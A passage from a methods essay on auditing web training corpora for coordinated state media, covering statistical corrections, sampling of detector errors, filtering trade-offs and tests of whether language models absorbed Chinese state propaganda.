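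| 0.99 | 15.9% | 1.6% |

The formula gives a negative estimate of prevalence whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls such estimates meaningless, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets them to zero. This zero is not evidence that a topic is clean. In one case in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents, the checker flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the defects it missed.

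Correction is especially unreliable when coordinated text is very rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a language model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. At a true rate of about one in a thousand, almost any false-positive rate would produce more false positives than real cases. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that had passed an initial search, 78% of which human reviewers confirmed. An auditor can likewise correct rates within a narrow topic or a set of keyword matches, but should avoid correcting a single rate for the whole corpus.

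Correcting for a classifier's errors sometimes makes almost no difference. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study, a classifier flagged 26.1% of add-ons for AI agents as vulnerable. The corrected figure was only slightly higher, at 26.5%, because the number of vulnerable add-ons the classifier missed was close to the number of safe ones it flagged.

The sensitivity has to refer to the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* could offer only a rough illustration because it measured sensitivity for types of defect, while the formula required it for individual conversation turns. An auditor who has found 70% of a network's sites can't assume a sensitivity of 0.70 for documents, because the missing sites may hold the most documents. The values should also come from similar topics, because a detector may easily recognise a network's war stories but miss its football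 reports.

The estimated share of coordinated documents needs a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty in the detector's sensitivity and specificity as well as the number of documents in the topic. Suppose both topics have 1,000 documents, and the auditor estimated sensitivity from 200 coordinated documents and specificity from 500 others. The approximate 95% interval for the share is 11% to 18% in the topic with 12% flagged, and 0% to 2.4% in the topic with 2.1% flagged. If the second topic had a million documents, its interval would still reach about 2%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate.

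### Small topics

If an auditor finds 3 flagged documents among 20, the flagged share is 15%, but the evidence is weak. The Wilson interval, which Stranisci and colleagues used for their flag rates, works better for small counts than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For a share *p* of *n* documents, its 95% limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. The interval is 5% to 36% for 3 flags among 20 documents, but 13% to 17% for 300 among 2,000. If there are no flags among 20 documents, it runs from 0% to 16%. The usual formula would give 0% to 0%, as if 20 documents could prove that a topic was clean.

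These intervals cover only sampling error. If the auditor checked every document in the corpus, the flagged share is exact for that corpus, and an interval mainly helps in judging what another crawl might contain. The interval also assumes that documents are independent, but pages from the same operator are not.

A cluster bootstrap partly solves this problem by resampling whole groups. In the study of AI reviewers, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, varied the sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected share, repeating this 10,000 times. An auditor could resample sites instead of papers, or owners if one operator runs many sites. The dam has only 21 owners after merging, so about 36% of the resamples would leave out the network. The interval would be too wide to be useful, so a count of owners may be more informative.

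Setting a minimum size avoids the worst cases. Stranisci and colleagues analysed only regions with at least 50 sentences, which excluded seven of the 17. Carragher required at least five identified owners per country, and also ran the analysis on just the 42 countries where at least 20 sites had known owners and those sites together had at least a quarter of the country's news traffic. A corpus audit needs a similar coverage rule, because the effective number of sources means little if nobody knows who owns most of the sites.

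### Thousands of topics at once

An auditor can test whether a topic has more flagged documents than its size and the baseline rate would predict. With a baseline of 2%, a topic of 200 documents should have about four flags. The chance of 12 or more, which is the test's *p*-value for a topic with 12 flags, is below one in a thousand if the documents are independent.

A low *p*-value is less convincing when thousands of topics are tested. Suppose 100 out of 5,000 topics have an excess of coordinated text, and the test detects 80 of them. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the test would also flag about 245 of the other 4,900 topics, so about three-quarters of the flagged topics would be false alarms.

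The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics. The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the value in position *k* with

*k* × *r* / *M*,

where *M* is the number of topics and *r* is the chosen false discovery rate. The auditor then finds the last *p*-value that does not exceed its limit and flags that topic and every topic before it. The example below uses five topics and a rate of 5%.

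| Position | *p*-value | Limit | Flag? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

Testing each topic at the 0.05 level without the procedure would also have flagged the fourth topic. Stranisci and colleagues used the procedure to compare identity groups.

The procedure controls false alarms about whether a topic's flagged share exceeds the baseline, but a topic can exceed the baseline without being dominated. If 2.2% of the documents in a topic of 100,000 are flagged and the baseline is 2%, the *p*-value is tiny, but almost 98% of the documents are unflagged. It is better to test whether the flagged share exceeds the cut-off for dominance. Treating one operator's pages as independent also makes the *p*-values too low, and the procedure can't correct that.

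### Choosing a response and a cut-off

The right cut-off depends on what the developer will do with a flagged topic. A corrected share of 5% may be enough to have a person read some pages, since that takes little effort. Deleting a whole topic requires much stronger evidence because it also removes every independent document.

A simple rule compares the two kinds of harm. If *a* is the harm from losing an independent document and *b* is the harm from keeping a coordinated one, deleting the whole topic is worthwhile only when the coordinated share exceeds

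*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the developer considers losing an independent document four times as bad as keeping a spam or coordinated one, the cut-off is 80%, and the dam topic should stay. The developer has to judge this ratio because the audit data can't measure it, but writing it down at least lets other people challenge it.

Other responses can reduce the network's influence on the dam topic without deleting everything:

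| Response | Network documents | Independent documents | Network's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% |
| Delete the network's pages | 0 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Keep a random 29% of the network's pages | 857 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Use each independent page 2.5 times | 3,000 | 5,000 | 37.5% |
| Add 5,000 independent pages | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |

Deletion works less well with an imperfect detector. At the sensitivity and specificity used above, the detector would miss 900 network pages and delete 40 independent ones. Network pages would still make up 31% of the remaining text.

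Repeating good text is one way to change the weights. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text in small languages up to 2.5 times when training their European model, TildeOpen. They stayed below three to four repetitions because a model is more likely to memorise its training data at that level. They repeated text to balance languages, and nobody appears to have tested repetition as a remedy for propaganda.

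Adding sources helps most when a topic has few independent ones, but the new sources must also be independent. Li and colleagues gave four language models articles from state media and asked them about 251 disputed territories. Using articles from all the countries involved made the answers more consistent across languages than using one country's articles alone, but the answers agreed less often with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy. The models read the articles while answering rather than training on them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about pretraining. It suggests that a rival government's propaganda is a poor substitute for independent reporting.

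A developer can also label documents and postpone the decision. *What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), a review of 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, reports that Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later in development. Labeling keeps independent text in the dataset and lets a later team reverse a mistake, but the network's pages keep their full weight unless someone acts on the labels.

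### TildeOpen's filter for Russian text

TildeOpen's developers removed whole topics because of propaganda, which is rare. Bergmanis and colleagues say they know of no earlier language model trained with such a filter. They began by blocking web domains in every language, including the Pravda network and outlets banned under EU law. They describe compliance with the bans as a legal obligation, so they did not have to choose a cut-off for the banned outlets.

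The 200 vocabulary clusters for the remaining Russian text came from latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Removing the clusters on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects cut about 5% of the Russian documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion of the model's 2 trillion tokens, more than any other human language except English, German, French and Polish.

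Bergmanis and colleagues treated Russian differently because of the law in Russia, where most Russian-language web text comes from. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Russia also widened its restrictions on "LGBT propaganda". They argue that Russian text on these subjects therefore overrepresents the state's view, while writers in the model's other languages can disagree openly.

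This is a sensible reason to suspect a shortage of independent sources. But the researchers did not report how much text in each removed cluster came from the state or from independent writers, so readers cannot calculate the share, the ratio or the effective number of sources. The filter may also have removed Russian-language journalism written outside Russia, which those laws restrict much less. The researchers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural detail from places such as forums.

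The filter's effect on the model is also unknown, because the researchers could not afford to train a second version without it and had not formally tested the model for political bias. They warn that the model's answers may still reflect Russian propaganda. The model could still learn about the removed subjects from text in other languages, which is a point in the filter's favour.

### What else filters remove

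Evidence from filters for harmful language suggests caution when removing text based on its vocabulary. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to five samples of English Common Crawl pages, each with about 103,000 documents. They linked the people named in the pages to a database of gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

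| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock list and the toxicity classifier removed text about women at clearly higher rates than text about men. Pornography is part of the reason, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed text. The quality filters removed more text about men, but they kept most of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged. Removing a lot of text therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter removes the intended text.

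Stranisci and colleagues later found a similar problem with mentions of transgender people. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The rates for ordinary web text would be much lower, because this sample includes only flagged sentences. Dialect can also affect what filters remove. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open corpora often underrepresent African American Language, and it cites earlier evidence that C4's blocklist removes it disproportionately.

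None of these studies tested TildeOpen's filter or any other filter for propaganda. But deleting a cluster on LGBT subjects could easily remove LGBT people's own writing along with the abuse. The loss would be greatest in a language where the law already discourages people from writing about these subjects.

Reading a sample before deletion can catch some of these errors. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this percentage doesn't apply to filtered text in general.

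The students also considered what harm keeping or removing each sentence could cause. They cited politically slanted framing as a reason to remove 17 sentences and the value of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54. Reviewers of a suspected propaganda topic could answer the same questions if they also know who published each page.

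## Measuring how accurate the audit is

The auditor has to measure the detector's error rates before correcting a topic's flagged share. No web corpus comes with labels showing which documents are coordinated, and reading a document is often not enough to label it, because its wording may not show who directed it.

The rarity of bad documents makes recall especially hard to measure. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the variance of a recall estimate from a random sample of *N* documents as

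*R*(1 − *R*) / (*N*ε),

where *R* is the true recall and ε is the share of documents that are bad. Only the bad documents in the sample help to measure recall. If the true recall is 70%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 323 bad documents. An auditor would have to read about 16,000 documents to find that many if 2% were bad, and 323,000 if 0.1% were. Accuracy, the share of all documents labelled correctly, is much easier to measure but nearly useless. When one document in a thousand is bad, a detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate.

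### Reading a sample by hand

The usual first check is to have two people label the same sample independently. The sample should be stratified, with a set number of documents drawn from each group, such as each language or score range. Precision is easier to measure than recall because it requires reading only flagged documents.

Waight and colleagues used a check of this kind to choose a cosine similarity of 0.2 as their cut-off for a match. They drew random pairs from five similarity bands between 0 and 0.5. Each pair consisted of a CulturaX document and a scripted newspaper article that shared some five-word sequences. Because fixed expressions recur in any language, two research assistants judged whether the overlap was more than independent writers would produce. In the band from 0.2 to 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% of pairs and the other in 94.8%. Both rates rose in the higher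 bands. Even if the lower rate applied to every match, the match rate for the whole corpus would drop only from 1.64% to 1.40%.

The assistants agreed on 88.2% of the pairs, but two people who label at random will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The assistants' kappa was 0.66, which implies that they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, because one answer was much more common than the other. They found it harder to decide whether two texts had the same central subject, agreeing 75% of the time with a kappa of 0.55.

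The test supports the claim that most matches involve copying, but the assistants did not judge whether the copying was coordinated. The cut-off was chosen partly using the same labels, so precision might be slightly lower on a fresh sample. The sample had no articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app, though Waight and colleagues expect similar results for those. The sample is also of little use for estimating recall, because every pair in it already shared a five-word sequence.

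Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, made a labelled set for harmful web pages in general. They used GPT-4o to narrow a million random Common Crawl pages to about 50,000 that might be harmful. Two experts then labelled 491 pages, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.77. Against these labels, a more careful GPT-4o prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for harmful pages overall. Recall was only 0.57 for "ideological harm", a category that includes health disinformation and political radicalisation.

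Those recall figures are probably too high for the whole crawl, because they give little information about the roughly 950,000 pages that the first filter rejected. That filter caught all of the about 200 relevant pages the researchers tested it on, but they had found those pages through popular search engines, which may return more obvious examples than a random crawl.

### How many documents the audit missed

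Suppose a detector correctly flags 5,000 coordinated documents and leaves a million unflagged. The auditor reads 300 of the unflagged documents at random and finds none that are coordinated. If a share *p* of the unflagged documents is coordinated, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 1% of the unflagged documents are coordinated. That could still be 10,000 documents, in which case the detector found 5,000 out of 15,000, a recall of one third.

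| Unflagged documents read, none bad | Highest plausible share of bad documents | Documents missed | Lowest plausible recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 83% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 98% |

The result is also sensitive to a single document. If one of the 300 were bad, the best estimate would be 3,333 missed documents, and the estimated recall would fall from 100% to 60%. The lowest plausible recall would be about 24%.

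Sampling by score can narrow this range, because documents just below the cut-off are much more likely to be bad than the rest. Suppose the detector looks for five-word sequences from a reference collection, and 900,000 of the million unflagged documents contain none. These cannot include a copied passage of five words or more, so an auditor who is looking for copies can leave them out. The auditor divides the other 100,000 into two bands and reads 150 documents from each, with these invented results:

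| Similarity score | Unflagged documents | Read | Bad | Estimated number missed | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10,000 | 150 | 30 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Above 0 but below 0.1 | 90,000 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 0 | 900,000 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The best estimate of recall is 5,000 / 7,000, or 71%. Even if both bands were at their upper limits, recall would be 53%. A random sample of 300 from the same million documents would have a 55% chance of containing no bad documents. In that case, the auditor would know only that recall was probably above one third.

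Each document read in the upper band represents about 67 documents, and each one read in the lower band represents 600. The calculation has to weight them accordingly. Without the weights, 30 bad documents out of 300 would suggest that 10% of the 100,000 were bad, when the weighted estimate is 2%.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a test of this method on a classifier for paragraphs about wages. Recall was 0.950 in the full sample. Estimates from random samples and from samples with 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands were both close to this on average, but their spread was 0.034 for random sampling and 0.014 for sampling by score. Marchant and Rubinstein choose documents in batches, using the labels from each batch to choose the next. Their method matched or beat simpler ones in all but one of seven tests.

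Score sampling still misses whatever the detector cannot recognise. A translated article would be among the 900,000 documents with a score of 0, so the 71% is the recall for copied text only. An auditor who wants to count translations and paraphrases has to sample those documents too. If all 300 documents in such a sample were clean, up to about 9,000 of the 900,000 could still be bad.

### TrustRank's test sample

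Search-spam research offers a model for a hand-judged test set. To test TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues drew 50 sites from each of 20 PageRank groups, which gave important sites a much better chance of selection. They chose this over a simple random sample because most sites in such a sample would have been tiny, hard to judge, and rarely seen by users in search results. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom group had 5 million, so each sampled site represented fewer than two sites at the top and 100,000 at the bottom.

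The researchers did not weight their results to allow for this, so the 82% of usable sites that they judged good is not an estimate for the web. The same applies to their precision and recall. They defined precision as the share of good sites among those above a chosen trust score, and recall as the share of all good sites that were above it. An auditor looking for bad documents would define both measures for bad documents instead.

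The third measure in the TrustRank paper, pairwise orderedness, needs no threshold. A pair of sites is an error if a spam site scores at least as high as a good one, and the measure is the share of pairs that are not errors. TrustRank reached about 0.95 on the 500 sampled sites with the highest PageRank. But pairs of two good sites or two spam sites automatically count as correct. Only about 30% of pairs in the full sample have one site of each kind, so a score that got all of those wrong would still reach about 0.70. Counting only the mixed pairs makes the measure easier to interpret.

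Gyöngyi judged the sites himself, which took weeks because he had to look at many pages on each site and at the sites they linked to. The researchers acknowledge that using one of themselves as the judge could bias the results, but say they could not find a search-company expert with enough time. Gyöngyi instead watched such experts at work and tried to apply their methods. A second judge who did not know the TrustRank scores would have been a useful check. The researchers kept the test sample almost separate from the seed set used as the algorithm's input, with only five good sites in both.

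Of the 1,000 sites, 252 were unusable, including 96 that no longer existed and 56 that were empty. An auditor should expect similar losses and sample extra sites. Because covert networks often abandon domains, judging the archived pages of offline sites is better than dropping them all.

### Hiding known sites and planting documents

An auditor can also hide part of a known network from the detector and check how much of it the detector finds. If the auditor removes 30 sites from a list and the detector finds 24 of them, the estimated recall for sites is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%. The auditor has to remove the hidden sites' articles from the reference collection as well as their names from the list, because otherwise the detector could match the sites to their own articles, which would inflate the recall estimate.

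The difficulty of the test depends on which sites the auditor hides. If the auditor hides sites at random, each one probably has near-identical sites still on the list. A harder test would start with only the five Pravda portals that VIGINUM first examined and check whether the method finds the 41 portals for Ukrainian towns and the 147 older ones. Even this test is easier than finding an unknown network, because investigators have already managed to connect these sites. Its recall is therefore probably an upper limit for unexposed networks.

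To test the detector on material that investigators may never have seen, the auditor can plant marked documents in a private copy of the corpus and count how many the audit finds. Graf and colleagues used planted passages to measure losses in filtering, and the same approach works for detection. The documents should never go on the live web, where a crawler could collect them for a real corpus.

The planted set should include exact copies, edited copies, paraphrases, translations and copies inside long pages. In a hypothetical test, a detector finds 98% of exact copies, 60% of edited copies and 10% of translations. Its recall is 56% if the test has equal numbers of each. If a real network's output is 80% translations, with the rest split equally between exact and edited copies, recall drops to 24%. A planted test can therefore measure recall for each kind of text, but overall recall depends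 on the mix, which the auditor has to estimate from known networks. The auditor can also slip planted documents into the sample that people read, to measure how many the readers miss.

### Topics that should be clean

Testing the detector on topics that nobody has much reason to manipulate helps measure false positives. Waight and colleagues used soccer and the weather, citing earlier research on which subjects the Chinese state controls. If a detector flags 1.6% of the pages on such a topic and none of them is coordinated, its specificity there is 98.4%. Some of the flagged pages may be true copies of state media, in which case the specificity is higher.

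A detector's specificity on soccer pages may not carry over to political pages. An independent article about a party congress has to use official titles and may quote official speeches, so the detector could easily flag more independent pages about politics than about sport. It is better to test the detector on political pages that the crawler captured before the network existed. The crawler records the capture date, so the publisher cannot falsify it. This check would have raised doubts about Brandizzi's list of Pravda domains, since many of its matches date from before the network launched portals under that name.

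### Repeating the audit with another reference set

A result from a single collection of known texts may reflect how the collection was put together. Waight and colleagues' second search, which used general state news, guards against this. Its Xinhua articles cover 2012 to 2022, and its transcripts of the evening news programme *Xinwen Lianbo* run from 2016 to June 2025. The gap between political and other documents appeared in this search too, and it held when the researchers separated the scripted newspaper articles from the app's articles. The 5% sample they used for the state-run news had about 9.5 million documents, so sampling error is not a serious concern for the overall rate.

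The check makes it unlikely that the difference between topics comes from a quirk of one collection. But it used the same five-word sequences and the same cut-off, so any weakness in that method would affect every result. The collections also come from a single media system and probably share some articles.

A second reference set can also provide a rough estimate of recall, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose set A leads to 5,000 coordinated documents and set B leads to 4,000, with 3,000 documents found through both. Set A led to 75% of the documents found through set B, so its estimated recall is 75%, and the estimated total number of coordinated documents is about 6,667. This assumes that the two sets lead to documents independently. If both are more likely to lead to widely copied articles, as two collections of state news might be, the true recall is lower.

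Waight and colleagues also compared searching for site names in the full web address with searching only in the domain, and got almost the same results. They ran small tests of precision and recall for several domains, but write that a robust estimate is hard to get at this scale, especially for recall.

### Whose labels to use

Any of these tests can give a precise answer even when the labels it uses are disputed. Ratings of news sites are the easiest labels to obtain. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. It then combined the six sets into scores for 11,520 domains, estimating missing ratings statistically.

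Raters whose scores correlate highly put sites in a similar order, but they may still disagree about where to draw the line between reliable and unreliable. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) compares two rating organisations whose criteria are similar but not the same. Coverage varies even more. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combine ratings from many organisations, whose lists range from 13 to 11,519 domains.

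Combining lists also requires judgement. One of Science Feedback's sources, the French weekly *Courrier International*, translates articles from foreign newspapers and describes those newspapers in words, so an analyst had to turn the descriptions into scores. Science Feedback tries to limit bias by accepting only raters that commit to non-partisanship, with no available evidence to the contrary.

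Critics object that reliability ratings carry political judgement. Agreement between raters does not fully answer this objection, since the raters may have similar views. NewsGuard's analysts judge how well a site meets nine criteria, and someone had to choose those criteria and their weights, although NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* calls the criteria "apolitical". Nieman Lab describes a proposal to treat a politically diverse audience as a sign of quality instead, but the proposal was tested against NewsGuard's ratings of 3,765 sites, so the test relied on the same judgements. The article also notes that crowds can generally tell good news sites from bad ones, but that nobody has shown how well crowd ratings resist manipulation.

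The more basic problem is that a site's reliability doesn't show whether it is part of a coordinated operation. One person working alone can run an unreliable site, and a covert portal may publish accurate football scores. Ratings can help identify credible sources, but an auditor should not treat a low rating as evidence of coordination.

Government attributions address who controls a site, and may draw on intelligence that researchers lack. But governments may withhold the evidence, and they have more reason to expose a rival's network than their own or an ally's. An attribution like VIGINUM's, with published domains, server addresses and source code, is much easier to check than one published without evidence. Researchers' lists can usually be inspected too, though they can contain errors, such as ordinary newspapers with "pravda" in their names.

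Careful wording can reduce the role of political judgement. Waight and colleagues use "state-coordinated media" because "propaganda" can serve as a "political cudgel" against opposing outlets. An auditor can ask whether a government appoints a site's editors or whether the site copies without credit, rather than whether its views are acceptable. Where lists of coordinated publishers still disagree, the auditor should publish the result for each. Suppose every list includes the publishers of 400 of a topic's 1,000 documents, and one government's list also includes the publishers of another 200. The coordinated share is then either 40% or 60%, so with a cut-off of 50%, the topic counts as dominated by coordinated content only if the auditor accepts that government's list.

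### Language models as annotators

Language models can label far more documents than people can, but their labels may lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, producing 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses with these labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and for half with the smallest. Newer models may do better, but the study found that even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions.

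The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology and framing, which are closer to what an audit needs. It approached 70% when a result was near the threshold for statistical significance, so an auditor should be especially careful with topics near the cut-off for dominance. Errors in the models' labels hid real differences more often than they created false ones. But Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. An auditor should therefore fix the model and prompt before seeing any results.

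More labels do not solve the problem. The false positive rate was about 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. By contrast, when Waight and colleagues used a language model to judge chatbot answers, their results hardly changed after they corrected its judgements with a random sample that three assistants had labelled.

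Other studies have found biases that could affect particular topics:

- Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models. Eighteen rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people.
- Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, found bias and unstable judgements among 17 models that labelled hate speech in Bangla. Larger models were not reliably better.
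- *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that social-desirability bias, a preference for answers that seem acceptable, materially distorts estimates of how common something is.

None of these studies tested labels for coordination, but a model might rate an article as more suspicious because its author has a Russian name. An auditor can check for this by changing the name and running the model again.

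*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) is more reassuring about bias. It compared three models with human annotators on four datasets and found that annotators' demographics were not the main influence on whether a model agreed with them. Models had the most trouble with texts that people also disagreed about. Baumann and colleagues, however, found no correlation between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Both can be true because a few errors on easy texts can still change the result of a statistical test if they all go in the same direction. The model therefore still needs to be checked when human readers mostly agree.

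Accuracy figures for one model do not apply to another. Mendu and colleagues had tuned their prompt for GPT-4o, so they expected it to do worse on other models. Recall fell from 0.79 with GPT-4o to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B and 0.03 with a version of DeepSeek's R1. An auditor who changes models partway through, or whose provider updates the model, has to measure the error rates again.

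Language models are safest for narrow questions that a person can check from the page, such as whether the page concerns the disputed dam or credits a news agency. If a model reads only the text, its answer about who controls a site is a guess. Its training data may also include the coordinated articles it is classifying. Waight and colleagues found that further training on scripted news made a small model more favourable to China's government, and a model with that slant could label the official account as neutral reporting. The human-labelled sample should therefore include known coordinated articles in every language the audit covers, and error rates should be reported separately for each language.

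## Testing whether a model learned from the flagged content

Coordinated text that dominates a topic may still have little effect on a model trained on the corpus. The weakest test for an effect is to compare the model's answers to the same question in different languages, which can reveal a slant but not its cause. In a memorisation probe, the model is given the start of a known text, and if it reproduces the rest, that is evidence that it has seen the text. The strongest test is to train models on controlled mixtures of text and compare their answers.

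Waight and colleagues used all three tests in the five studies that followed their search of CulturaX. The commercial models they tested, which are now old, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic. They ran the tests between November 2023 and February 2025. They report having since replicated the memorisation test and two of the language comparisons on the newest models available at publication in 2026. The article doesn't include figures for these reruns, so the percentages below apply only to the older models.

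### Comparing answers across languages

A model that answers in Chinese tends to draw more on the Chinese text in its training data. If Chinese state-coordinated media has influenced the model, its answers about China's government should be more favourable when it is asked in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5, with 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries. The questions asked, for example, whether a leader was a dictator or whether a parliament was corrupt. They translated every answer into the other language, so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which answer came from the Chinese-language question. For questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For the other questions, the average was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected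 from guessing, although the Chinese-language answers were clearly more favourable for some of these questions and clearly less favourable for others.

The researchers then used 828 questions about six countries to test four models, with language models as judges. On questions about China, the judges chose the Chinese answer for 68.8% of Claude Sonnet's pairs, 88.2% of Claude Opus's, 72.6% of GPT-3.5's and 84.0% of GPT-4o's. The larger model from each company had the higher percentage. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. For Russia and North Korea, the judges chose the Chinese answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, which is consistent with Chinese text also being more favorable to those governments.

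Questions from real users produced the same pattern. The researchers took 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In a sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% wanted information or an opinion. Slanted answers could therefore reach people who read these texts but never used the chatbot.

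The last comparison covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. This rule links each language to one government's media and excludes languages such as Spanish. Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, about 134 per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. For countries with little press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. For countries with the freest media, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models' were somewhat less favourable in the local language.

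The models' answers in the languages of countries with free media were no warmer about those countries. This counts against the alternative explanation that people write more warmly about their own country whether or not the state controls the press. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages and found that the pattern was specific to the country where the language is spoken. The results were similar when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and also when they used Chinese, except with Claude Sonnet.

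These checks don't establish that state-coordinated articles caused the difference. Press freedom varies with wealth, education and the amount of text online, any of which could affect a model's answers. Censorship could also produce the difference by removing criticism, without adding any documents to the corpus. An auditor who finds a language gap on a topic should therefore check whether the flagged documents can explain it. If the corpus has almost no flagged text on the topic, the cause is probably something else.

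The gap can also come from institutions not usually considered propagandists. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found strong signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way, especially when a language is spoken mostly in one country.

### Prompting a model to complete known text

Memorisation probes test whether a model was trained on particular wording. Waight and colleagues used lasso regression to find the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese text in CulturaX. For comparison, they chose about 1,000 phrases typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared the model's continuation with the real ending.

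The comparison used normalised edit distance, which is the number of characters one has to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The researchers counted a phrase as memorised if the score was below 0.4. This threshold allows for small differences in punctuation or wording, but an ending that gets the main fact wrong can also pass. For example, changing "met in Nanjing" to "met in Beijing" takes three replacements in 14 characters, a score of 0.21. Two research assistants labelled 110 pairs and found that the measure became much less reliable above 0.4.

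The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the comparison phrases. The researchers deliberately chose common, distinctive phrases that a model was likely to have memorised, so these rates do not measure how much of all state media the models memorised. They estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases, so easy guessing does not explain the result. With 30-word phrases, the rates were lower for both groups, but every model except GPT-3.5 still reproduced the state-coordinated phrases more often.

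Many of the phrases were party slogans, such as calls to strengthen the "Four Confidences". A model could have learned these from a company's website or a critic's article without seeing any of the scripted news. To look for whole articles, Waight and colleagues took 6,499 scripted reports that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. They chose three consecutive sentences at random from each report and gave every model the first half. The five models produced 50 matches from 37 different passages:

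| Model | Passages reproduced | Share of 6,499 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus | 26 | 0.40% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 10 | 0.15% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 0.14% |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1 | 0.02% |

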